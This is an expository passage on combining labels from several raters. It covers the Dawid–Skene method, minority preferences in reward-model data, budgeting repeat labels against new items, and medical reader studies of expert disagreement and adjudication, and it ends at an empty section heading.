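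*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests another stopping rule that works on the same principle. The method estimates how reliable each rater is and stops buying labels for an image once confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, this made it possible to label about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another.

Many trials use a different shortcut. A doctor at the hospital labels every patient, and a central expert rechecks only the suspected events. The final label is then "event" only if both say so. False alarms become rarer, because both have to make the same mistake, but the expert cannot recover an event that the first doctor missed. If the two err independently, the rates are:

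φ = φ₁φ₂

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂

Suppose the hospital doctor errs 10% of the time in each direction and the expert 5%. Together they wrongly count 0.5% of non-events as events and miss 14.5% of events, so the trial measures 85% of the true difference. That is better than the 80% from the hospital doctor alone but worse than the 90% from an expert who checks everyone. Kahan and colleagues point out that it is odd to trust a doctor to rule events out but not to rule them in. They suggest that the hospital doctor should instead send the expert every case that could be an event.

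Their objection is weaker when researchers report the ratio of event rates in two groups. If doctors miss the same share of events in both groups and raise no false alarms, both measured rates fall by the same proportion and their ratio stays the same.

Preference data would have the same problem if experts rechecked only the answers that raters had flagged as harmful. Rechecking the answers that raters disagreed on is safer because it treats both labels alike.

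### Estimating each rater's reliability

A vote gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), the data came from five anaesthetists who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

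The model assumes that each patient belongs to one true class. Each rater has a table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each label for each true class. For example, an anaesthetist might give patients in class 1 the label 1 on 86% of occasions and the label 2 on 10%. The model also assumes that, once the true class is fixed, raters err independently. Let π(k) be the share of items in class k, and let θ₁(k, l) be the probability that the first rater gives label l to an item in class k, with θ₂ for the second rater and so on. Then the probability that an item with labels l₁, l₂, … belongs to class k is proportional to:

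π(k) × θ₁(k, l₁) × θ₂(k, l₂) × …

If we knew the true classes, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable classes. The method alternates between the two:

1. Take provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote, which is where *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) starts.
2. Estimate the class shares and each rater's error rates from the provisional answers.
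3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each class for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting an item that is 64% likely to be in a class as 0.64 of an item.

In an invented example, three raters, A, B and C, each choose the better answer in the same 100 preference pairs. All three agree on 47 pairs. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each rater has a single error rate and that the first and second answers are equally likely to be better.

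Judged by majority vote, A is right on 89 pairs, and B and C on 79 each. From these figures, the formula gives B and C a 64% chance of being right on the 11 pairs where they outvote A. Recounting with the formula's probabilities for every pair lowers A's accuracy to 88% and that of B and C to 75%. The chance that B and C are right on the 11 pairs then falls to 54% in the next round and to slightly less than 50% in the round after that. The estimates eventually settle at 95% for A and 70% for B and C, which makes A 78% likely to be right when outvoted. The estimates favour A because A agrees with each of the others on 68 pairs, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If B and C were the accurate ones, they would agree with each other more often.

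Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the anaesthetists' ratings and found almost no uncertainty about the class of 40 of the 45 patients. They warn that the traditional calculation tends to push probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommend a Bayesian version that keeps track of the uncertainty. Some variants pool information across raters, which matters when each rater has labelled only a few items.

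The error tables can represent a threshold disagreement too. Pullin and colleagues use data on five dentists who looked for decay in dental X-rays. All five saw none in 1,880 teeth, and the fifth dentist alone saw decay in another 789. In the fitted model, the first four are very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth is very accurate on decayed teeth and less so on healthy ones. But the model infers the true boundary between healthy and decayed teeth from its assumptions and the pattern of labels, so only an examination of the teeth could confirm it.

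### When the minority is not mistaken

The assumption of one true class is a problem when raters have different tastes. Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs and make no mistakes. They all agree on 60 pairs. On the other 40, seven always prefer the more detailed answer and three the shorter one. Starting from a majority vote, the Dawid–Skene method immediately converges on an estimate that the seven raters are 100% accurate and the three are 60% accurate. It gives the detailed answer a 100% probability of being the true one, even though 30% of raters consistently preferred the other. If the project had hired three raters who preferred detailed answers and seven who preferred shorter ones, the method would have chosen the shorter answer with the same certainty.

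If all 100 pairs divide the raters in this way, the three appear to be wrong every time, so the model counts their vote for a short answer as evidence that the detailed answer is better.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference pairs, with a tie as a third possible label. They openly assume that each pair has one "true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct. The model still treats a difference in taste as an error. In training, they give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, down to half the maximum. This helps to protect minority preferences, but the method has already marked the raters who hold them as unreliable. If the majority had reliability scores of 100% and the minority 60%, a seven-to-three split would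 count as roughly 80 to 20, so the pair would look less contested than it was. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods on several benchmarks, but these results don't show whether the raters with low reliability scores were careless or had different preferences.

### Keeping raters' labels separate

An alternative is to train a model on each rater's own labels without first deciding who is right. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) did this with photographs of the retina. Its network had a shared body and 31 outputs. Thirty of these each learned to predict one ophthalmologist's grades, and the last learned to predict the grades of all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 photographs. Each photograph trained only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it. For a new photograph, the network averaged all 31 predictions.

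Guan and colleagues trained networks on doctors' grades of retinal photographs and tested them against labels that three retina specialists had settled by discussion. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion assigned the wrong grade, out of five, to 23.83% of photographs. Giving the network a separate output for each doctor reduced the error to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each output reduced it to 20.58%. Cleaning the labels first with a Dawid–Skene-style method gave 23.74%, almost no improvement over averaging. The cleaning seems to have removed useful information about each doctor's habits. A project can therefore keep disagreements in its training data and still use one adjudicated standard for testing.

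Later theory supports this if the model's form fits the data well. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that in that case, training on all the separate labels beats training on majority votes. If the form fits badly, majority votes are safer, though learning from them is slower. Majority votes also make a model overconfident because they exaggerate preferences. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a majority of five raters will choose it 68% of the time.

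Keeping raters' labels separate does not solve the problem if the reward model outputs only one score per answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models trained on majority votes with reward models trained on every individual label. Both kinds favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Developers also cannot always recover the groups of raters afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

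A recent method corrects for the way each person uses a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale while others stay near the top. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a straight line that converts the reward model's score into that person's score. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulled each rater's slope and starting level towards the average. The weight on the rater's own figure is:

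τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's figure. If the two are equal, the estimate falls halfway between the rater's own figure and the average.

This reduced the typical error in predicting scores by 8.58%, compared with using one line for everyone. It could not improve the prediction of which answer a rater prefers, because, as Raj proves, a rising straight line never changes the order of two scores. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% before and after. The method is therefore useful where the size of a score matters, such as in the last stage of training, but it does not resolve disagreements about which answer is better.

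### Repeat labels or new items

With a fixed budget, each repeat label means one fewer new item can be labeled. Dorner and Hardt prove that, if the budget is large enough, one label per item is best for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exception.

A rough version of the argument compares the gap between the classifiers with the random noise in its measurement. Using three times as many items makes the gap 1.73 (√3) times as large relative to the noise. Taking a vote of three raters on each item widens the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the raters' error rate. That factor is never more than 1.5, and it is 1.27 when raters err 16% of the time.

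Dorner and Hardt leave open whether a tie-break could change the result, but by the same rough comparison it does not. At 16% error, labeling with a tie-break takes an average of 2.27 labels per item and improves the ratio by a factor of 1.27. Using those labels on new items instead improves it by √2.27, or 1.51.

The proof assumes that unlabelled items cost nothing. If they are expensive, labelling each item more than once becomes a better use of the budget. At a 16% error rate, the tie-break overtakes single labels once preparing an item costs more than about 1.1 times the price of a label, and a full vote of three overtakes them at about 2.3 times. Another pair of chatbot answers costs very little to generate, but a photograph of a rare disease, or a prompt that a specialist has to write, can easily cost more than a label.

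For training, the evidence is mixed. Networks can tolerate a lot of random error. Guan and colleagues replaced half the labels in a set of handwritten digits with wrong ones, and the trained network's error rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. But when Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller added noise to the same kind of data in *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), relabelling old examples became more valuable than adding new ones as the noise increased. The studies that Dorner and Hardt review are also mixed. Repeat labels worked better for some decision trees with very noisy labels, while new examples worked better when researchers fine-tuned language models on labels with realistic noise.

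Developers can also spend the money on better pairs. When human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each comparison by finding the best of several answers and comparing it with another. But the paper underestimates how many comparisons this takes. It allows about log₂ N to find the best of N answers, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight answers, a knockout has three rounds but requires seven comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats collecting comparisons as a problem of experimental design, in which the developer chooses each new comparison, and the person to judge it, based on where the reward model's predictions are still uncertain.

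Adding data without such selection can be nearly useless. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing to a reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. The curation involved choosing and correcting pairs as well as checking them, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of repeat labels alone.

Collecting several labels per pair is most justified in test sets, where developers often want to know more than which model is ahead. A reward model that always picked the better answer would score only 84% against single labels with 16% error, and 93% against a majority vote of three. Adding more pairs would not correct the 84%. A team that knew the error rate from a verified sample could correct the overall score, but it still would not know which labels were wrong. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, uses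 one randomly chosen label per pair for training and a majority of four for testing.

A test of how well a model predicts the *spread* of opinion needs many labels per item, because a single label cannot distinguish a pair that splits people 60 to 40 from one everyone agrees on. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more repeatable comparisons than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item after allowing for differences between raters, especially with measures sensitive to the spread. These findings are compatible with Dorner and Hardt's proof because the proof concerns accuracy against a majority label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges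 Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

Dorner and Hardt's proof also fails when label errors favour the worse model, which could easily happen with preference data. A reward model trained on one group's labels may learn that group's preference for confident answers, and then score well on a test labelled by the same group. Repeat labels can reduce the problem as long as most raters are right about each pair. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer, a majority vote of three will choose it 65% of the time, and the developer would do better to spend the money on checking the facts.

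## How much medical experts disagree, and why

How much a vote helps depends on how often raters are wrong and whether they are wrong on the same items. To see how experts behave in practice, researchers run reader studies, in which several experts independently judge the same cases.

### Breast biopsies

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 of 240 biopsies, from one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. They used four categories, from least to most severe: benign; atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

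Three leading specialists set the reference standard by diagnosing all 240 biopsies independently, then settling their differences in four full-day meetings. The 115 pathologists matched the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists chose a milder category | Pathologists chose a more severe category | Panel members' own first diagnoses agreed |
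|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Of the 1,706 diagnoses that differed from the panel's, 1,495 (88%) were only one category away. Tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, and pathologists have to decide where one category ends and the next begins. But a difference of one category still matters, because a woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have unnecessary surgery or radiation.

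The panel members also disagreed with each other. Working alone, all three gave the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240 biopsies (75%). Their first diagnoses matched the final ones 90.3% of the time, but this figure is inflated because they chose the final diagnoses themselves. Elmore and colleagues state that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. In 17 cases where the panel initially split, its final diagnosis differed from the one most pathologists gave. Using the pathologists' choice as the reference standard for those cases barely changed the results.

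The 75.3% figure does not estimate agreement in everyday practice. Atypia makes up 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, but Elmore and colleagues made it 30% of their test so that they could measure agreement on it precisely. The choice of cases can greatly affect such figures. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of earlier studies in which pathologists mistook at most 3.2% of benign lesions for DCIS when the cases were consecutive, random or stratified samples, but as many as 34% in some studies of cases sent for a second opinion. Agreement on a set of difficult preference pairs would likewise be a misleading estimate of agreement across a whole dataset.

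Pathologists had some idea of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel on 63% of the diagnoses for which they wanted a second opinion and on 82% of the rest. But they didn't want a second opinion on most diagnoses, so about 800 of the 1,706 disagreements with the panel were on diagnoses for which they hadn't wanted one. A project that adjudicated only the items its raters felt unsure about could miss nearly half of the disputed labels.

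### The eyes of premature babies

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of babies born very early, in which the blood vessels of the retina grow abnormally and can cause blindness. An important sign that a baby needs treatment is "plus disease", in which the arteries at the back of the eye are twisted and the veins are swollen. *Expert Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016) explains that the definition relies on comparison with a standard photograph. There is also an intermediate category, pre-plus.

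*Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2016) compares how eight specialists classified photographs as plus, pre-plus or normal. All had more than ten years' experience and had published research on the disease. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0 to 0.75. Individual specialists matched the reference standard on 80% to 94% of the photographs in a set of 100, and on 29% to 79% in another set of 34.

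Doctors also disagree when they examine babies in person. *Use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* reports that, in a trial of freezing treatment, a second examiner disagreed with the first in 12% of cases about whether a baby had "threshold disease".

### Psychiatry and written criteria

Psychiatry is probably the closest medical parallel to preference data, because most of its diagnoses have no laboratory test. Around 1970, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than British ones, and it was unclear whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) describes a 1971 study in which psychiatrists from both countries watched the same videotaped interviews and still disagreed, so the patients could not be the whole explanation. Other researchers then found poor agreement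 on most psychiatric diagnoses, and the profession responded with explicit written criteria and structured interviews.

Under the current American criteria, major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. This rule settles whether insomnia counts and whether four symptoms are enough, but two psychiatrists who follow it can still disagree about whether a patient's tiredness is severe enough to count as a symptom.

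Clinicians using the criteria still disagreed a lot. In field trials of the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Borgohain and Mariathas report that kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the most reliable of 23 diagnoses, below 0.20 for the least reliable, and 0.28 for major depression. Some of the disagreement may be due to patients telling the two clinicians different things, which could not happen if both watched the same videotape. The trials had no comparison group working without written criteria, so they don't measure how much the criteria helped.

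In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, most of the disagreement between pathologists remained even among those who followed the same guidelines. Nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, the UK and the US graded DCIS in 425 women as low, intermediate or high. Kappa was 0.50 overall and 0.58 among those who used only the UK guidelines. The guidelines may not account for all of that difference, since pathologists who share them may also have had similar training.

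A diagnosis is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and even perfect agreement does not guarantee that. If the only criterion for depression were whether a patient cried during the interview, psychiatrists would agree almost perfectly but misdiagnose many people. Similarly, a developer could get near-perfect agreement by telling raters to always prefer the longer answer.

Lin gives a numerical example with language models instead of psychiatrists. Lin combined 11 models with different instructions and scoring methods to create 880 "raters", which scored eight symptoms of depression in each of 189 interviews. The benchmark was a questionnaire that the participants had filled in. Most raters were internally consistent, meaning that their scores for the eight symptoms fitted together well. But a rater's consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well it distinguished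 participants above the questionnaire's cut-off from those below it. A rater can be consistent but wrong if one mistaken overall judgement of a person affects all eight scores.

Consistency across rewordings of the instructions was more informative. Raters whose scores changed little between Lin's versions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. A preference project could run a similar check by rewording its question for a sample of pairs, although Lin's result may not carry over to people.

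### Agreement on order, disagreement on categories

The specialists who disagreed about plus disease still largely agreed on which photographs looked worse. When Campbell and colleagues arranged the photographs by severity, they found that each specialist had a consistent personal cut-off. One might start diagnosing plus disease at the 15th photograph and another at the 25th. A statistical model based only on which photograph was scored and which specialist scored it explained 82% of the variation in scores for one set of photographs and 66% for the other.

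In a companion paper, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested this by having six specialists judge 34 photographs in two ways. When the specialists classified the photographs, their weighted kappa averaged only 0.27. They also compared photographs in pairs and said which showed worse disease. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking for each specialist with the Elo method from chess, which, like a reward model, infers scores from comparisons. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, and no two had a correlation below 0.74.

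The contrast between 0.27 and 0.84 is somewhat exaggerated. A correlation between rankings does not depend on cut-offs, and 34 photographs form 561 pairs, so a ranking can average over many more judgments than a single classification of each photograph. Still, the specialists could not have reached a correlation of 0.84 if they had seen very different things in the photographs.

Cut-offs can also change over time. In a third paper in the series, Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017) compared how specialists classified the same 34 photographs in 2007 and in 2016. The two groups ranked the photographs by severity in nearly the same order (correlation 0.94), but 30 of the 34 received a higher average score in 2016. Anyone who combined labels from the two years would see an increase in disease that had not happened.

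These differences seem to affect treatment. In *Variability in Plus Disease Identified Using a Deep Learning-Based Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Choi, Brown and colleagues (2020) used software to score photographs of 168 eyes for severity, from 1 to 9. Doctors had diagnosed plus disease in all of these eyes and started treatment. The median score was 8.5, but some eyes scored as low as 1.1. One of the 11 doctors routinely diagnosed plus disease in milder cases than the others did. The doctors had looked directly into the eyes, so they may have seen signs in some low-scoring eyes that the photographs missed.

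Other medical researchers have begun to collect comparisons instead of grades. In an experiment in *Improving Annotation Quality and Overcoming Data Scarcity in ML-Based Medical Image Analysis* (Bergström, 2025), six readers judged how thick the airway walls looked in 75 images from lung scans. When they graded the thickening as none, mild, moderate or severe, some readers rated no images severe and others rated about 20% severe. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.4 for the grades and about 0.6 when the readers compared images in pairs.

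To calculate the second figure, the researchers converted each reader's ranking back into four grades, with the same share of images in each grade for every reader. This by itself removed differences in cut-offs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the comparisons. Comparisons also take more work, but a hybrid method, in which readers first graded the images and then refined the order through comparisons, reached the same agreement with fewer comparisons.

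### How much of a disagreement is due to cut-offs?

Lin uses a simple identity to split the disagreement between two raters who answer yes or no:

total disagreement = difference in their "yes" rates + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement

Some disagreement is unavoidable if one rater says "yes" more often than the other. In one of Sim and Wright's examples, two clinicians rated 100 patients. One clinician alone said "present" for 6 patients, and the other alone said it for 38. Of their 44 disagreements, 32 (38 minus 6) follow from their different rates and 12 do not. In the other example, the 44 disagreements were split 21 to 23, so only 2 follow from different rates.

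The same calculation works for the breast biopsies at the boundary between benign and anything worse. The pathologists diagnosed benign tissue 855 times where the panel saw something worse, and something worse 267 times where the panel saw benign tissue. At least 588 of these 1,122 disagreements therefore arose because the pathologists diagnosed abnormalities less often than the panel. Clearer definitions might remove many of those 588, but the other 534 could have other causes.

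The identity can make cut-offs look more important than they are. Lin's reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 40% of participants on average, and different "yes" rates accounted for 38 of those 40 percentage points. But when a rater says "yes" to nearly everyone, little disagreement of any other kind is possible. When Lin made the raters select equal numbers of people, they still disagreed on 18% of participants because they ranked them differently.

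### Skill and thresholds in radiology

Raters also differ in skill. A rater who lowers the threshold for a diagnosis misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms, while a more skilled rater can do less of both. Suppose two radiologists each read X-rays from 100 similar patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia. One diagnoses pneumonia in 10 patients and is right about 8. The other diagnoses it in 15 and is right about 7. The second radiologist makes more diagnoses and still misses more cases, so a lower threshold cannot be the only difference between them.

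*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) found that radiologists in the US health system for military veterans who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Scheduling assigned patients to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix. The study counted a probable miss when a patient whose X-ray had been read as clear was diagnosed with pneumonia soon afterwards. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in the radiologists' diagnoses.

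Less skilled radiologists tended to have a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. This makes sense, because they have more trouble telling who has pneumonia, and missing a case is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that improving skill would do more good than making everyone use the same threshold, because a less skilled radiologist who was told to make fewer diagnoses would miss even more cases.

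*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a study of six examiners looking for cancer in a salivary gland, hints at something similar. Two of them were worse at distinguishing malignant from benign cases and also called cases malignant more readily. Six people are too few to establish a general rule.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu could separate skill from thresholds because they had information about what happened to the patients. Most reader studies have only the readers' opinions, so they can show how much experts disagree but not who is right. If pathologists choose "benign" in 35% of their readings of cases the panel calls atypia, they may be missing abnormalities or the panel may be seeing too many.

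Follow-up does not always show whether a diagnosis was correct either. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten biopsies that pathologists originally reported as showing atypia but later disagreed about. In all ten patients, the next tissue sample was benign and the next annual mammogram was normal. The original diagnosis could still have been correct, because atypia raises the risk of cancer without making it certain, and the first biopsy may have removed all the abnormal cells.

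### What comparisons can and cannot fix in preference data

AI developers who collect preference pairs already avoid one major cause of disagreement among medical experts, which is that some are stricter than others. Suppose a strict rater scores every answer two points lower than a lenient one on a scale from 0 to 10. They would disagree on every score but always agree on which of two answers is better, because the strict rater takes the same two points off both.

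Comparisons don't help when raters value different things. Suppose one answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and another scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. A rater who gives accuracy 80% of the weight values the answers at 8.2 and 6.6 and prefers the first. A rater who gives accuracy 30% of the weight values them at 6.2 and 8.1 and prefers the second. The two raters agree about every fact and use the same scale, but they choose different answers.

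Readers who compare airway walls judge one property, while people who compare chatbot answers must weigh several at once. The high correlations for plus disease are therefore no reason to expect similar agreement about which answer is better. If two raters disagree about a pair, a difference in strictness is unlikely to be the cause, so the developer should look for mistakes, unclear instructions about priorities, or real differences in taste.

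Thresholds also matter when raters do more than pick an answer. Wang and colleagues asked raters how much better the preferred answer was, and one rater's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". They also removed a pair if any single rater declared both answers invalid, so the strictest rater effectively decided which pairs stayed. A developer could have all raters judge the same set of examples, then adjust for each rater's habits. Lin similarly used 40 participants with known questionnaire results to reset each model's cut-off. Average disagreement on the remaining participants fell from 40% to 20%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%.

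Developers should measure how much graders differ in strictness before they spend money correcting for it. Borgohain and Mariathas studied physicians who judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, so adjusting for each physician's general strictness would have achieved very little.

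Comparisons also cannot replace thresholds altogether. A doctor cannot tell which babies to treat from a ranking of 34 eyes by severity. Similarly, a developer who knows that raters prefer one answer about a drug dose cannot tell from this whether that answer is safe enough to show to users, since both answers may be dangerous.

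## Voting and discussion compared on the same cases

How a team settles a disagreement can determine the final label. Suppose three doctors grade a photograph of the retina as "none", "none" and "moderate". A majority vote gives "none", while a rule that accepts any doctor's finding gives "moderate". If the three discuss the photograph, either side may persuade the other.

### How panels reach a final label

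Some teams adapt the third-rater tie-break. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, two ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a third graded those on which they disagreed about whether disease was present. The researchers took the median grade. If three grades are "none", "mild" and "severe", a vote has no winner, but the median is "mild".

Other teams let a senior expert decide. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience chose the grade, so a single dissenter could trigger a review even when a majority vote would have settled the grade. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which compared AI and expert answers about patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist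 decided the questions on which two annotators differed. If the haematologist declined to answer, the researchers dropped the question.

Panels that discuss their disagreements may meet in person or exchange written comments, with or without names attached. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually anonymously and over several rounds. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, adapted this method for patients with suspected dementia. Three experts first assessed each patient alone through a web form. They then met to discuss the patients they disagreed about, and a facilitator made sure all three could give their reasons. Each expert took about six minutes to assess a patient alone, and the three took nearly nine minutes to discuss one.

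A composite rule replaces the panel with a formula, chosen in advance, for combining several test results. For instance, researchers might count a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test detects the microbe. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that such a rule is transparent and treats every patient alike, but can use only a few tests. A panel can interpret each result in light of all the others.

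External verification, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness, can correct the result of any of these procedures. But follow-up takes time, some patients drop out, and doctors test some of the remaining patients more thoroughly than others. Handels and colleagues gave their panel two years of follow-up on each patient, and only one of the three experts considered that long enough.

Researchers also have to decide what a panel may see. If the panel sees the result of a new blood test before making the diagnosis used to judge that test's accuracy, the test will look more accurate than it is, because its result influenced the diagnosis. This problem, known as incorporation bias, would also arise if preference raters could see a reward model's scores while making the labels meant to test it. One remedy is to have the panel diagnose each patient twice, first without the test result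 and then with it.

### What studies leave out

Most studies don't describe their panels well enough for anyone to repeat the work. Bertens and colleagues found 81 studies, published up to May 2012, that used a panel to set the reference standard. Of these, 67 (83%) left out key information about who was on the panel, what the members saw or how they decided. Only 29 (36%) explained how they handled disagreements. Thirteen of those used discussion, ten brought in another expert, three gave the panel more information, two took a vote and one averaged the members' scores.

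Bertens and colleagues counted 17 combinations of how panel members first assessed a patient, how the panel decided and what it did about disagreements. The phrase "consensus diagnosis" often hid these differences, because some researchers used it for a diagnosis reached by group discussion and others for any diagnosis by a panel. Reporting had not improved over the years.

More recent work has similar gaps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the US had approved for analysing images of the eye. Researchers had tested the products' accuracy on 167 datasets. One grader labelled 29 of them, two graders labelled 43, and three or more labelled 41. For the remaining 54, nearly a third, the studies did not report how many graders there were. Most studies gave the graders'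 profession, but few gave their years of experience.

Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the images on which the grader and the AI product disagreed. This favours the product, because the review can turn some of its apparent errors into correct answers but cannot catch the mistakes it shared with the grader, so its measured accuracy can only go up. A study of Thailand's national screening programme, which first appeared as *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018), guarded against this. Besides the disagreements about moderate or worse disease, the specialists reviewed 1,250 randomly chosen photographs on which the local grader and the AI system had agreed. Developers who use a language model as one of their preference raters, and send people only the pairs on which it disagrees with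 a human, would need a similar sample of the pairs on which the two agree.

### A vote and a discussion by the same three specialists

Krause and colleagues kept the grades that their three retina specialists gave before discussion, so readers can compare a vote with a discussion by the same people. The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 of the 1,813 gradable test photographs. Discussion made the grade more severe on 97 of them and milder on 16.

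After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse, the usual threshold for referral. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and in 22 of the 25 the majority had seen no disease. False alarms were much rarer, with the vote grading only 10 of the other 1,603 photographs as moderate or worse. The weighted kappa between the voted and final grades was 0.91, which indicates excellent overall agreement even though the vote would have left about one in eight patients who needed a referral without one.

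Most of the changes probably occurred because small signs are easy to overlook. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel also graded the photographs, and their majority vote differed from the panel's final grade on 193 of them. A retina specialist who reviewed these attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, the tiny red dots that mark mild disease, and 39 to confusion between a real lesion and an artefact such as dust on the lens. Another 30 came from disagreement about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. Discussion works well for the first two kinds of error because one person can point to a dot or a speck of dust and the others can look again.

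The 11.9% figure probably overstates the advantage of discussion. The specialists sharpened their definitions as they talked, and some of the 25 photographs may have changed grade for that reason alone. A second vote under the new definitions might have missed fewer. Krause and colleagues also judged the panel's earlier votes against its own final grades, which no scan or later examination confirmed. On the other hand, the specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so any mistake that all three made at the start remained in both sets of labels.

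The choice of labels also affected how much the model's measured performance improved with sharper input images. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the discussed labels, but only by about 0.01 when measured against the voted labels.

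This makes sense given what the voters missed. A microaneurysm could fill one pixel or less in the smaller images that the original model used, but filled about seven in the larger ones. A model can find more microaneurysms in sharper images, but the majority vote was "no disease" for 58 of the 125 photographs that the panel finally graded as mild. A model that found the microaneurysm in one of those photographs would be marked wrong under the voted labels. A team that relied on the vote could easily have decided that the larger images were hardly worth the extra computing.

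Krause and colleagues could adjudicate this carefully because they did so only for their tuning and test photographs, not the far larger training set. The final model was much better than its predecessor, but it also had more training images and a newer design, so the improvement does not show how much the adjudicated tuning labels contributed.

Discussion can also change findings that doctors act on. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 36 experts classified stages of sleep from recordings and adjudicated 4,543 cases. Adjudication significantly revised measurements that matter for treatment.

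### Two panels reading the same X-rays

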